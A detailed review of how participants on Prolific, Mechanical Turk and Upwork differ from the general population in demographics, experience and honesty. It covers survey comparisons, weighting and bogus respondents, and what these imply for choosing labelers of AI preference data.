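About 30 percent of the public were graduates in the Pew survey that Tang and colleagues used as their benchmark. Prolific's British participants also seem to skew toward graduates. *Are we measuring loneliness in the same way in men and women* used a Prolific sample recruited to match the British population on age and gender, and 289 of the 498 participants (58 percent) had a degree.

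Balancing a sample by ideology doesn't balance it by religion. In Hallin and colleagues' sample, a third of participants were conservative, a far higher share than an open Prolific study would probably get. Yet 95 of the 456 participants were atheists or had no religion, and another 108 were agnostic, undecided or believed in a higher power without belonging to a religion. Together, these two groups made up 45 percent of the sample.

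The political version of Prolific's representative sample, which balances party instead of ethnicity, is probably the better choice for political prompts. But it doesn't balance ideology within each party, so the Independents could still be mostly liberal. Prolific plans to add education and socio-economic status to its representative samples, but for now "representative" overstates how well they match the population. The American Association for Public Opinion Research advises against calling any volunteer panel representative, as Langer (2026) reminded its annual conference in *Opt-in Online Research*.

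### How much weighting a Prolific sample needs

A researcher can weight a Prolific sample on the traits that the quotas miss, but weighting has a cost. When some people count for much more than others, the results depend heavily on those few people and become less precise. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

*n*ₑ = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

Here *w* is each person's weight. If all weights are equal, *n*ₑ is the number of people. Pauketat and colleagues weighted their 1,510 Prolific participants by age, sex and race, which reduced the effective sample size to 1,269. Applying the formula to the published shares suggests that nearly all of this reduction came from the shortage of Hispanic participants, who each had a weight of about 2.4.

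Weighting to correct for education would reduce the effective sample size far more. Only 0.7 percent of the Prolific sample, about 11 people, had not finished high school, compared with roughly 11 percent of the public, so each of them would have to count about 15 times. Weighting on the survey's five education levels alone would cut the effective size from 1,510 to around 600. A researcher would probably merge the two lowest levels or cap the weights. That would keep the effective sample larger, but people who had not finished high school would still have almost no influence on the result.

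Prolific uses its pool for election polls. Its poll of October 21 and 22, 2026 put the Democrats about 11 points ahead, and the company describes itself as one of the most accurate pollsters of that year's midterms. Even an excellent polling record would be weak evidence that the unweighted pool is representative, because a pollster can weight responses by party or past vote, which predict the next vote very well and have known national totals. Preference comparisons cover thousands of subjects, and no such trait predicts people's preferences on all of them.

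### Answers compared with Pew's

A skewed sample can still give the same answers as the public if the skewed traits have little to do with the question. Tang and colleagues tested this with 30 questions about privacy and security that Pew had asked 4,272 members of its randomly recruited panel in June 2019. In February 2022 they asked 800 Mechanical Turk workers and 1,600 people on Prolific the same questions. They recruited half of the Prolific participants through the platform's representative option and half with only a gender quota.

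The researchers compared samples using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the share giving each answer. On one factual question, 62.6 percent of the public answered correctly, 9.3 percent answered incorrectly and 28.2 percent were not sure. In the Prolific sample with the gender quota, the shares were 86.6, 2.8 and 10.6 percent. The differences are 24.0, 6.5 and 17.6 points, and half their sum is about 24, so roughly a quarter of the people in one sample would have to change their answers for the two samples to match.

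Across all 30 questions, the average distance from the public was 29 points for Mechanical Turk, 14 for the Prolific sample with the gender quota and 13 for the representative Prolific sample. The extra quotas reduced the distance by one point but raised the cost from $1,600 to $2,784 and the time from 2.5 hours to 49. Much of Mechanical Turk's distance was probably due to careless or automated answers, since 39 percent of its responses failed a check that asked respondents to define "digital privacy" in their own words, compared with fewer than 1 percent on Prolific.

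The averages combine very different results for different kinds of question. On perceptions of privacy, such as trust in companies, the representative Prolific sample was 5 points from the public. It was 7 points away on people's experiences and on their beliefs about what rights they should have. The gap was 23 points on factual knowledge, where Prolific participants were right more often, and 22 on questions about behavior, which mostly concerned social media use. Some of the behavior gap may be due to timing, because the surveys were almost three years apart, with a pandemic in between.

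Better knowledge is partly an advantage in preference labeling. Labelers who understand what a cookie is will reject a wrong explanation that many users would accept. They may also prefer a more technical explanation than most users want. The close match on privacy opinions is encouraging, but privacy divides Americans less clearly along party lines than abortion or guns do, so it would be risky to assume an equally close match on those issues.

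### Representativeness and attentiveness

*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (Stagnaro, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of platforms, covering 13,053 people. It scores each of the nine samples on how well it matched the population and how carefully people answered. According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, the researchers ran the same survey on Prolific, Connect, Mechanical Turk and several other sources between June 2022 and November 2023. They recruited twice from both Prolific and Connect to separate the effect of quotas from the effect of the platform.

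They scored representativeness by adding up each sample's absolute differences from the 2020 American National Election Study, on demographics and on political attitudes, so a lower score is better. Suppose a sample has 50 percent Democrats, 20 percent Republicans and 30 percent others, and the benchmark has 35, 30 and 35. The differences are 15, 10 and 5, so party adds 30 points to the score. Tang and colleagues used the same arithmetic but halved the sum. The score doesn't show the direction of the differences, so a sample that is too liberal can score the same as one that is too conservative.

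Lucid and Forthright, two commercial sources that use demographic quotas, came closest to the election study, both on the demographics their quotas covered and on attitudes. Prolific and Connect were less representative, but their participants were among the most attentive and honest. Lucid's respondents were among the least careful. Mechanical Turk without screening did badly on almost everything, and Stagnaro and colleagues recommended against using it. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, also found that people on Prolific were more likely than Mechanical Turk workers to pass attention checks and follow instructions.

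Quotas probably don't explain careless answers, since Prolific and Connect stayed in the top group for response quality with and without them. The researchers suggest that phones are part of the explanation, since about 70 percent of respondents on Lucid and Forthright answered on one, compared with less than 10 percent elsewhere. Reading two long chatbot answers side by side is much easier on a computer, but a rule against phones would exclude most of the people on Lucid and Forthright, the two sources that best matched the country.

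The survey began with two attention checks. Removing the people who failed them raised average response quality from 0.771 to 0.822 on the researchers' index, with the largest gains in the worst samples, and barely affected representativeness. But when Chandler and colleagues screened participants on Prime Panels, they removed disproportionate numbers of born-again Christians and people without degrees. Their test asked for synonyms, though, and a vocabulary test may well select for education in a way that an instruction to tick a certain box does not.

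Stagnaro and colleagues included two experiments that varied the wording of a question. Weighting recovered the average effect of the wording, even on Mechanical Turk, but not how that effect differed between groups of people. In all nine samples, Republicans also differed more from their counterparts in the election study than Democrats did. A developer who gives extra weight to conservative labelers from these platforms is therefore relying on people who are somewhat atypical of conservatives.

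### Whether measured traits explain the differences

If a platform's participants answer differently only because they are younger or more educated, a developer can correct the data by weighting on age and education. Researchers disagree about how often this is true.

Pauketat and colleagues found that the traits they measured explained very little. They used a Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, a method that economists developed to study wage gaps. It splits the difference between two groups' average scores into two parts:

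Ipsos mean − Prolific mean = Σ *b*ₖ(*x*ₖ,Ipsos − *x*ₖ,Prolific) + remainder

Each *x* is a sample's average on one trait, such as age, and each *b* is how much the score tends to rise with that trait. The sum is the gap that would exist if people with the same traits answered alike in both samples. The remainder covers everything else, including unmeasured traits. On moral concern for AI, the Ipsos sample averaged 2.94 and the Prolific sample 2.51. Measured traits accounted for 4.3 percent of this 0.43-point gap, or about 0.02 points.

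On four of the six indexes, the samples' measured traits predicted a gap in the opposite direction from the one observed. For example, on an index about the treatment of sentient AI, the Ipsos sample averaged 3.98 and the Prolific sample averaged 3.79. People who had read and heard more about AI tended to score higher on this index, and the Prolific sample had more of them. Based on all the measured traits, the Prolific sample should have scored about 0.23 points higher than the Ipsos sample, but it scored 0.19 lower. Weighting the Prolific sample to match the Ipsos sample on these traits would therefore have more than doubled the gap, to about 0.42 points.

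The remainder may reflect measurement problems rather than a deep difference between the two groups. If the income question was worded differently in the two samples, the decomposition attributes the effects of that wording to income. Careless answers would also be included in the remainder, and the results from Lucid suggest that commercial panels could have many of them. For example, 17 percent of the Ipsos sample said that sentient AI already exists, compared with 11 percent on Prolific. Some of the Ipsos respondents may believe it, and others may have clicked "yes" without thinking.

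Levay, Freese and Druckman had found nearly the opposite on Mechanical Turk, where controlling for about nine traits shrank most of the gaps. The choice of questions could explain much of the disagreement. Their questions were mostly political, and ideology, one of those traits, predicts political answers very well. It predicts concern for AI poorly, so even a large difference in ideology between the two samples would explain little of the gap in moral concern. Differences in politics accounted for only 1.7 percent of that gap.

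When Cohen and colleagues held age and education constant in a regression, the liberal lean remained on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk. The youth and education of these pools therefore can't fully explain their politics, and weighting on age and education alone would leave them too liberal. The researchers didn't control for religion, which might explain some of the remaining lean.

Demographic weighting has also done little to correct other kinds of answers. Tang and colleagues weighted their representative Prolific sample by age, sex, education and race, limited it to people who were under 50 or had some college education, and removed those who failed the text check. Together, these steps reduced the average difference between the sample's answers and the public's only from 13 points to 11. An earlier Pew Research Center study of ten samples found that how well a sample matched the public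 demographically was a poor guide to the accuracy of its other answers.

A developer could probably remove much of the skew on familiar political subjects by weighting labelers on ideology as well as demographics. But nobody knows in advance which traits to weight for a newer subject, such as how a chatbot should talk about its own feelings. The safer test is to give a small set of the same comparisons to a probability sample and see whether its members choose differently from the platform's labelers.

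### Upwork

This evidence may not apply to Upwork. Tang et al., Cohen et al. and Stagnaro et al. all left it out of their comparisons, presumably because hiring freelancers one by one is a slow way to run a survey. Upwork's freelancers sell particular skills, such as writing or programming, so there is no strong reason to expect the same mix of people as on a site for short paid tasks.

The small number of people hired is another source of skew. Suppose a third of Upwork's freelancers were liberal, close to the national share, and a developer hired 40 of them at random. By chance alone, the liberal share would be more than 7 points too high or too low about a third of the time. Real hiring isn't random, so the share could be much further off. The developer could measure the share by asking the 40 a few questions from a benchmark survey, which would be cheap and would describe the actual labelers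 instead of the platform's freelancers as a whole.

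## Experienced workers and repeated participation

A researcher who posted a study on Mechanical Turk could usually reach only several thousand of its 500,000 or more registered workers, and many of those workers had already done thousands of tasks. Researchers call participants non-naive if they have seen the same or a similar task before. Repeated participation is a separate problem from demographic skew, because a sample could match the census on age, education, religion and party and still consist entirely of people who take surveys for hours every day.

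### How many workers a task could reach

Researchers estimated the number of active workers with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, explain it with fish. Someone catches five fish, tags them and puts them back. The next day they catch four fish, and one has a tag. If the second catch is a random sample, about a quarter of all the fish have tags. Five fish have tags, so there are about 20 fish in total. The general formula is:

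*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two catches and *m* is the number of fish in both, so the example gives 5 × 4 / 1 = 20. On Mechanical Turk, a worker's account number serves as the tag. In spring 2015, two researchers each posted a large survey for American workers. 9,950 people took one survey, 3,014 took the other, and 1,839 took both. The formula gives 9,950 × 3,014 / 1,839, or about 16,300 workers.

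Stewart and colleagues based their main estimate on a version of the method that allows for people joining and leaving. They applied it to records from seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia, which covered 33,408 workers between January 2012 and March 2015. They estimated that the average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in any three-month period, and that all seven together could reach about 11,800.

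Paying more did not help a laboratory reach more workers. The estimate was 8,400 workers for the lowest-paying quarter of tasks and 6,200 for the highest-paying. Larger batches did reach more workers, with estimates rising from 3,400 for the smallest to 11,400 for the largest. The researchers thought both results fitted a pool in which the most active workers take tasks quickly and crowd out everyone else. If they were right, a developer who posted a small, well-paid labeling job would have got mostly experienced workers.

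The simple formula assumes that every worker is equally likely to take each survey. If some workers are much more active than others, they appear in both samples more often, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. Suppose a platform has 1,000 workers, of whom 100 have a 50 percent chance of taking any given survey and 900 have a 5 percent chance. Each survey would attract about 95 people, and about 27 would take both, nearly all of them from the more active 100. The formula would then give an estimate of about 330 workers, a third of the true number.

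*Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) measured how unequally active workers were. From March 2015 to July 2017, the researchers posted a 30-second survey every 15 minutes, paid five cents per response, and let each worker answer once every 30 days. They received 84,511 responses from 39,461 people. A simple formula that assumes equal activity gave an estimate of 13,410 workers for April and June 2015. But that assumption could not explain the responses, because too many people answered only once in 28 months and too many answered repeatedly.

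The researchers then fitted a model in which each worker has their own chance of answering. They estimated from it that 78 percent of workers had never answered and that about 178,800 people had been available at some point during the study. Of two other methods that allow for unequal activity, one gave a minimum of about 98,000 and the other a range of 125,000 to 130,000. The total is quite uncertain but was clearly far above 13,000.

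Difallah and colleagues also calculated that about 2,450 workers were available at any given moment, but this result is much weaker. They multiplied the number of workers by the average chance of answering in a monthly round, which gives the number of people expected to answer in a month. The survey had room for only about 96 people a day, or 2,900 a month, so the figure may mostly reflect how often the researchers posted the survey.

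Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, counted workers directly from the records of TurkPrime, now called CloudResearch. At least 250,810 workers had completed a task through TurkPrime, more than 226,500 of them in the United States. Between 80,000 and 85,000 Americans were active in a typical year, and between 15,000 and 30,000 in a typical month. More than half of each year's workers were new, though some of these may have been experienced workers taking their first task through TurkPrime. The company also had a commercial interest in showing that the pool was not exhausted.

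These numbers conflict less than they seem, because they cover different periods and different customers. Stewart and colleagues estimated how many workers one laboratory could reach in three months, while Difallah and colleagues estimated how many people worked on the platform over more than two years. The smaller number is the better guide for a developer who needs labels within a few weeks.

### A few workers do most of the tasks

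The work was very unevenly divided among workers. In records pooled from 132 academic studies, 7,498 workers completed 16,408 tasks, an average of just over two each. The busiest 1 percent of workers did 11 percent of the tasks, and the busiest 10 percent did 41 percent.

Work is even more concentrated in TurkPrime's larger records. Robinson and colleagues grouped workers by how many tasks they had completed on Mechanical Turk. The most active 5.7 percent, fewer than 5,000 Americans in a typical year, did 42.2 percent of the tasks posted through TurkPrime. The least active group, workers with fewer than 1,000 completed tasks, made up 72.4 percent of the pool but did only 12.3 percent of the tasks. On average, a worker in the most active group did about 44 times as many tasks as one in the least active group.

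Robinson and colleagues mainly blamed researchers for this, because most studies admitted only workers with at least 100 completed tasks and a 95 percent approval rate. The first requirement alone excluded about 35 percent of workers. But their experiment suggests that dropping the requirements would have changed little. They opened one study to everyone, and only seven of its roughly 250 participants had completed fewer than 100 tasks, while about 63 percent had completed at least 5,000. Experienced workers took most of the places before newer workers could. In a separate survey of 300 workers, 55 percent kept a list of favorite requesters whose new tasks they watched for.

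Newcomers took part when researchers reserved places for them. Robinson and colleagues restricted another study to workers with fewer than 50 completed tasks, and it filled in about a day, as fast as one with the usual requirements. A developer who wanted less experienced labelers would therefore have had to set a maximum number of completed tasks, because only lowering the minimum would have brought in the same experienced workers.

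The usual requirements also made an already secular pool look more secular than a cap on experience would have. In the study restricted to newcomers, 54 percent of participants were Christian, compared with 38 percent in the study with the usual requirements. When the researchers repeated the comparison about a year later, the figures were 51 and 34 percent.

The political difference was less consistent. Among people who named one of the two main parties, Democrats made up 60 percent of newcomers and 70 percent of experienced workers in the first comparison, but 72 and 74 percent in the second. In both comparisons, newcomers were much more likely to have no party preference. Difallah and colleagues found no relationship between how often people answered their survey and those people's sex, household income or household size, but they did not ask about religion or politics.

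### How often workers had met the same tests

Chandler and colleagues measured prior exposure by giving Mechanical Turk workers and Prime Panels members several well-known psychology tasks and asking after each one whether they had seen it before. One task, the Cognitive Reflection Test, has three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one of them, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat is $1 more expensive, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people think of ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

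In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Some participants decide whether to steer it onto a track where it will kill one person, and others decide whether to push a bystander in front of it. The disease problem asks people to choose between a safe and a risky response to an outbreak, and describes the results either as lives saved or as lives lost. In the last task, people estimate the height of Mount Everest after seeing a number that is far too high or far too low.

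Robinson and colleagues used the same tasks to compare experienced workers with newcomers. The table shows the percentage of each group who said they had seen a task before. The Prime Panels figures include only members who passed the word test.

| Task | Mechanical Turk / Prime Panels (Chandler and colleagues) | Over 100 tasks / under 50 (Robinson and colleagues, first study) | Over 100 tasks / under 50 (second study) |
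|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 78.7 / 19.1 | 75.0 / 27.6 | 85.4 / 20.5 |
| Trolley problem | 61.2 / 11.0 | 63.8 / 14.0 | 75.5 / 9.9 |
| Disease problem | 25.3 / 6.9 | 32.3 / 2.3 | 45.0 / 2.0 |
| Mount Everest | 5.6 / 6.6 | 5.6 / 3.1 | 13.9 / 3.3 |

Newcomers to Mechanical Turk had about as little exposure as members of a market-research panel. This suggests that the high exposure came from time spent on the platform, not from the kind of person who joined it.

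The figures depend on people's memories and honesty. Among Prime Panels members who failed the word test, 22 percent said they had seen the Mount Everest task before, more than three times the share among those who passed. Presumably some of them clicked "yes" carelessly. Other people may have forgotten tasks they had done. But neither problem could plausibly explain a gap as large as the one for the Cognitive Reflection Test.

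### Where exposure changed the answers

Prior exposure mattered most on tests where people could learn the right answers. On the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test, Mechanical Turk workers averaged 1.18 more correct answers than Prime Panels members who passed the word test, and scored about as well as students at top universities. People who had seen the test before did better, even after Chandler and colleagues controlled for demographics.

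That result could also mean that reflective people take more surveys. In a separate experiment, however, 100 workers answered both the original test and a new one whose questions had the same structure but different content. The number of tasks they had completed predicted their scores on the original test (correlation 0.23) but not on the new one (0.04). Experienced workers had apparently learned the old questions without becoming more reflective.

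The trolley problem has no correct answer to learn, but prior exposure seems to have weakened its effect too. People are usually far more willing to steer the trolley than to push someone. This gap was 58 points among the Prime Panels members who passed the word test and 48 points among Mechanical Turk workers. After Chandler and colleagues removed the workers who had seen the problem before, the difference between the platforms was no longer statistically significant. However, only 173 workers remained, and their gap was 51 points, so the evidence is weaker than the loss of significance suggests.

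In the first study by Robinson and colleagues, the gap was 74 points for newcomers and 48 for experienced workers. In the second, it was 61 points for newcomers and 48 for experienced workers, a difference that could have been due to chance. The gap was larger for newcomers in both studies, but how much larger is uncertain.

Prior exposure to the disease problem made no detectable difference to the results. Describing the outcomes as lives saved instead of lives lost raised the share of Mechanical Turk workers choosing the safe program by about 33 percentage points, whether or not the researchers included workers who had seen the problem before. Robinson and colleagues also found no significant difference between newcomers and experienced workers.

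These comparisons are all between different people, but in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues gave the same people the same 12 tasks twice, up to a month apart. The effects were markedly smaller the second time, especially for people who got a different version of a task. Someone who has answered one version may try to stay consistent, or may see what the researcher is comparing. Deliberate consistency can't be the whole explanation, though, because results may change even when people don't remember the earlier study, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*.

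More recently, Fung, Hauser and Jacobson (2026), in *Participant Non-Naïveté and Effect Sizes*, tested 12 judgment and decision-making tasks and found that nine still produced the original significant effect with non-naive participants. This does not contradict the earlier experiment, because an effect can shrink a good deal and remain significant. Together, the results suggest that exposure more often weakens an effect than removes it.

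### Whether practiced workers are more attentive

Experience can also be an advantage. In *Attentive Turkers*, Hauser and Schwarz (2016) found that Mechanical Turk workers did better on attention checks than university students in participant pools, and argued that the workers learn from doing studies. In the comparison by Chandler and colleagues, 90 percent of Mechanical Turk workers passed all four attention checks, versus 78 percent of the Prime Panels members who had passed the word test. The most active workers in the survey of 300 were also more likely to be alone and less likely to be watching television or chatting online while they answered.

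But workers may learn to pass attention checks with practice. Robinson and colleagues also measured attention by checking whether people contradicted themselves on a long personality questionnaire, for example by claiming to be both organized and disorganized. In their first study, experienced workers and newcomers passed the attention checks at nearly the same rate, but 12 percent of experienced workers gave answers too inconsistent to distinguish from random ones, compared with 4 percent of newcomers. In the second study, 91 percent of experienced workers passed all the attention checks, compared with 79 percent of newcomers, but experienced workers were still slightly more likely to answer inconsistently. A developer who relied on standard attention checks could therefore overestimate how carefully experienced workers read.

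Newcomers are sometimes less careful than they were in these studies. Peyton, Huber and Coppock (2022) cite research finding that an influx of new workers to Mechanical Turk in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, made samples less attentive but more representative of the country.

The older findings are also weak evidence about Mechanical Turk's last years. O'Connel et al. (2025) screened 354 Mechanical Turk workers and 345 Prolific participants on attention, time taken and consistency, and judged that only 10 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers and 43 percent of the Prolific participants gave high-quality data. The low figures on both platforms suggest a strict standard, but the gap between them is large.

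### Experience on Prolific

Prolific's participant pool is much larger than the one most Mechanical Turk researchers could reach. *Support for the coverage EMA*, a 2026 hearing study, reports more than 200,000 active participants. Only 55 percent of applicants pass Prolific's entry checks, according to its *Product Updates*. As on Mechanical Turk, though, the number of active participants is a poor estimate of how many will see a given study. Places go mostly to people who are online when a study opens, according to the method note in *Using chills-inducing music to augment self-transcendence, emotional breakthrough, and psychological insight*. This favors people who check the site often.

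Customers can also select for or against experience. Damer (2016) announced a filter that lets them set a minimum or maximum number of earlier studies, citing repeated exposure to research materials. In practice, customers may use it to exclude newcomers. The hearing study required at least 25 earlier submissions and a 99 percent approval rate. Under a strict 99 percent rule, a participant with one rejection needs at least 100 submissions to qualify, so a single rejection is much more likely to exclude a newcomer than an experienced participant.

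It is less clear how often Prolific participants have seen particular tasks before, or how much of the work the busiest ones do. Stagnaro and colleagues compared nine samples, including how many studies people took and how often. *Data Quality of Online and Laboratory Participant Pools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compares participation across several pools, but its figures were still provisional in June. The Mechanical Turk exposure rates should not be applied to Prolific, because its pool is larger and its entry rules are different.

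### What experience could do to preference comparisons

The experiments on experience used surveys and psychology tasks, so their implications for preference comparisons are mostly inferences. The findings on speed are the easiest to apply. On the personality questionnaire, Mechanical Turk workers took an average of 3.5 seconds per item, compared with 4.7 for the Prime Panels members who passed the word test. Experienced workers in the first study by Robinson and colleagues finished in about 13 minutes, while newcomers took almost 18. A labeler who rushes through two long responses might judge them by length, layout or the opening lines. But practice could also make someone faster without making them less careful, and researchers can't tell which has happened from timing data alone.

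Experienced labelers might also learn to guess what the requester wants, since a rejection on Mechanical Turk cost workers their pay and lowered their approval rate. The experimental evidence is mostly against this. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports that explicit hints about what the researchers expected did not detectably change behavior among 2,254 people. Fung and colleagues also found that telling people a study's true purpose did not consistently enlarge its effects. These results should reassure survey researchers more than developers, because participants in a psychology experiment gain little by confirming its hypothesis, while a labeler who keeps disagreeing with the developer may lose the job.

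Labelers often don't need to guess what the developer wants. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model trained on preference comparisons, its researchers wrote the instructions, answered labelers' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and favored applicants who agreed with them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the researchers' statement that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In this arrangement, experience should make labelers better at applying the developer's rules. That would probably reduce the influence of labelers' own politics on subjects the rules cover but change it little on others.

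The effect of familiarity with AI writing is even harder to predict. Someone who has read thousands of chatbot responses may be tired of stock phrases and mark them down, or may have come to see bullet points and a cheerful opening as signs of a good response. The psychology experiments are of little use here because workers can learn the right answers to the Cognitive Reflection Test, while a choice between two writing styles usually has no right answer.

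Some research on real preference data examines labelers' inconsistency, though not their experience. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human feedback on AI. Removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Filtering by experience could have a similar effect if experienced labelers differ from newcomers in consistency, but the mixed results from Robinson and colleagues give no clear reason to expect a difference in either direction.

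A labeler's judgment may also change during a job. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how such changes in a labeler's state could distort preference labels and carry over into the trained model. It proposes a way to audit for this distortion, but the proposal is not evidence that the distortion happens.

Developers could test the effect of experience fairly cheaply. They could give newcomers and veterans the same pairs of responses and compare their choices within groups of similar age, education and politics to see whether experienced labelers choose differently. They could also show each labeler some pairs from their first day again after a few thousand comparisons to see whether the labeler's choices change with practice.

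## False identities and machine-written answers

Platforms learn most of their workers' traits by asking them, so false answers can make a reported skew too large or too small. Some paid survey takers answer without regard for the truth, some hide the country they live in, and some paste in text from a chatbot. These problems probably explain little of the skew in the older Mechanical Turk surveys or the Prolific ones, but they make data from Mechanical Turk's last years very hard to trust.

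### Bogus respondents

Survey researchers call people "bogus respondents" if they make no effort to answer truthfully and only want to finish quickly and collect the reward. Opt-in surveys attract them because anyone can sign up, sometimes more than once. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* describes a hypothetical person who uses five automated accounts to earn $30,000 a month from one-dollar surveys.

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) compared three ways of removing bogus respondents. Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults in November 2024, just after the presidential election. CloudResearch recruited them from Lucid. Lucid's members were among the least careful in the comparison by Stagnaro and colleagues, so the results are a poor guide to how many bogus respondents Prolific or Connect has.

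In one method, Pew asked four trap questions to which the honest answer is almost certainly no. It asked whether people used Fizzypress, an invented social network; had received payments in 2023 from a federal agency that closed in 1920; had served on a rare type of icebreaker; or had visited the International Space Station. Ten percent claimed to have visited the space station, and 18 percent said yes to at least one of the four questions.

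Another method was Sentry, CloudResearch's commercial screening system, which looks for people who agree with everything, ignore the question or paste in their written answers. It also checks respondents' devices and locations. For the last method, Pew asked respondents for their names and addresses and looked them up in a commercial database of registered voters. The table shows the results for the people who remained after each kind of screening.

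| | No screening | Trap questions | Sentry | Voter-file match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | – | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a nonsensical, irrelevant or AI-written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | About 12% |
| Average advantage of an answer listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

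Matching respondents to voter files made the sample worse. About half refused to give their details, and they seemed more honest than those who agreed. Only 3 percent of those who refused said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12 percent of those who gave their details. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been another person.

Sentry removed almost three times as many people as the trap questions did and left a sample of about the same quality, so it probably rejected many honest respondents. The second row favors the trap questions because they also catch people who say yes to everything. The advantage of the first-listed answer is a fairer test, and the two methods had nearly equal results on it.

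On a two-answer question about undocumented immigrants, 43 percent of respondents opposed letting them stay legally when that answer came first, and 34 percent when it came second. On balance, about 9 percent chose whichever answer they saw first. Labelers who do this when comparing two chatbot responses add noise if the developer shuffles the order, and a consistent error if it doesn't.

### Who they claim to be

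Bogus respondents are especially likely to say they are young or Hispanic. The trap questions flagged self-described Hispanic respondents 22 percentage points more often than White ones, and Sentry flagged them 19 points more often. Mercer suggests that bogus respondents do this because researchers want such participants, or because surveys often ask about Hispanic origin in a yes-or-no question and bogus respondents tend to say yes. The higher flag rates don't mean that young or Hispanic people are careless.

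Pew's comparison of six samples, surveyed in 2021, had already suggested the same. Kennedy's *Exploring the Assumption That Online Opt-in Respondents Are Answering in Good Faith* reports the shares of respondents who said they had served in the military. Among Hispanic adults, the figure was 29 percent in the opt-in samples, 9 percent in the panels that Pew and others had recruited by mail, and 4 percent in the benchmark. Among adults under 35, the figures were 27, 7 and 4 percent. Among people 55 and over, the figure was 17 percent in both kinds of sample, close to the benchmark of 14 percent.

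These figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic were bogus. If the genuine Hispanic respondents had served as often as those in the mail-recruited panels, and every bogus respondent said yes, the bogus share would be about 22 percent. It would be higher if some bogus respondents said no.

People who misreport their traits can also distort what a group seems to believe. According to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024), a December 2023 opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov was almost certainly wrong in finding that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. A developer who compared the choices of younger and older labelers could draw a similarly false conclusion about an age group.

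### Hidden locations on Mechanical Turk

Many customers restricted Mechanical Turk tasks to the United States, which gave workers elsewhere a reason to disguise their location. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) covered more than 60,000 interviews from six sources, one of them a crowdsourcing platform. On that platform, 5 percent of respondents had a foreign internet address, and 8 percent connected through a data center, a common way to mask a location. In the mail-recruited panels, the shares were 1 and 2 percent.

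The most common foreign location was the Seychelles, with 125 interviews. The islands have only about 95,000 people, but they host a data center used by companies that mask users' locations. Only 1 percent of the platform's respondents said they lived abroad. Pew Research Center also describes a test in which TurkPrime showed workers a picture of an eggplant. Of those connecting through such data centers, 89 percent called it a "brinjal", the usual word in Indian English.

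*Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Ryan, 2020) reported fraud in a study even though it had used CloudResearch's tools to block duplicate addresses, suspicious locations and workers with poor records. Ryan later got much better results from workers whom CloudResearch had vetted and approved.

Signs of false identities were worse by 2025. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific and required approval rates above 98 percent on both. Of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants, 41 percent had closely related internet addresses, while none of the Prolific participants did. This could mean that a few people were running many accounts, in which case one person's opinions would count several times.

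### How false traits change a measured skew

Random answers usually make a skew look smaller. Suppose 58 percent of a platform's genuine workers are liberal, compared with 28 percent of the public. If 18 percent of all respondents choose at random among "liberal", "moderate" and "conservative", the survey will show about 54 percent liberals, and the measured skew will be 26 points instead of 30.

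But bogus answers aren't always random. In the 2024 survey, respondents who said yes to ten or more questions favored Trump by 30 points. In Pew's earlier survey about the 2020 election, similar respondents favored Joe Biden by between 34 and 51 points. They apparently tend to name whoever won. Trump beat Harris by about 2 points, so the tie in the unscreened sample looked nearly right, but only because bogus Trump voters offset a surplus of genuine Harris voters. (This explains the shift after the trap questions and Sentry better than the shift after voter-file matching, which did not reduce the other signs of bogus answers.)

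The main findings about Mechanical Turk probably hold despite this problem. The 2010, 2013 and 2016 surveys came before the sharp decline in data quality, which Tang and colleagues date to about March 2018, and Chandler and colleagues excluded the few workers who failed their word test. The Prolific figures also look fairly reliable, since almost nobody there failed the written check in 2022. Figures for small groups, such as Hispanic or older workers, are the least reliable, because a few false claims can make up a large share of the group.

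Weighting can increase the damage done by respondents who lie about their traits. Suppose 80 people in a sample of 1,000 say they are Hispanic, and 20 of them are lying. To bring the group up to 18 percent, a researcher counts each of the 80 as 2.25 people. The 20 liars now make up 4.5 percent of the weighted sample instead of 2 percent, while genuine Hispanic respondents reach only 13.5 percent. Tang and colleagues removed the Mechanical Turk workers who failed attention checks and weighted the rest, but found that the answers were still not representative, even for people under 50 or with some college education.

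Honest-looking participants may also have a reason to misreport their politics. Conservatives are scarce on Prolific, so someone who falsely claims to be one could qualify for studies that few others can join. None of the research discussed here measured how often this happens, but such misreporting would weaken any attempt to balance a group of labelers by ideology.

### Workers' use of language models

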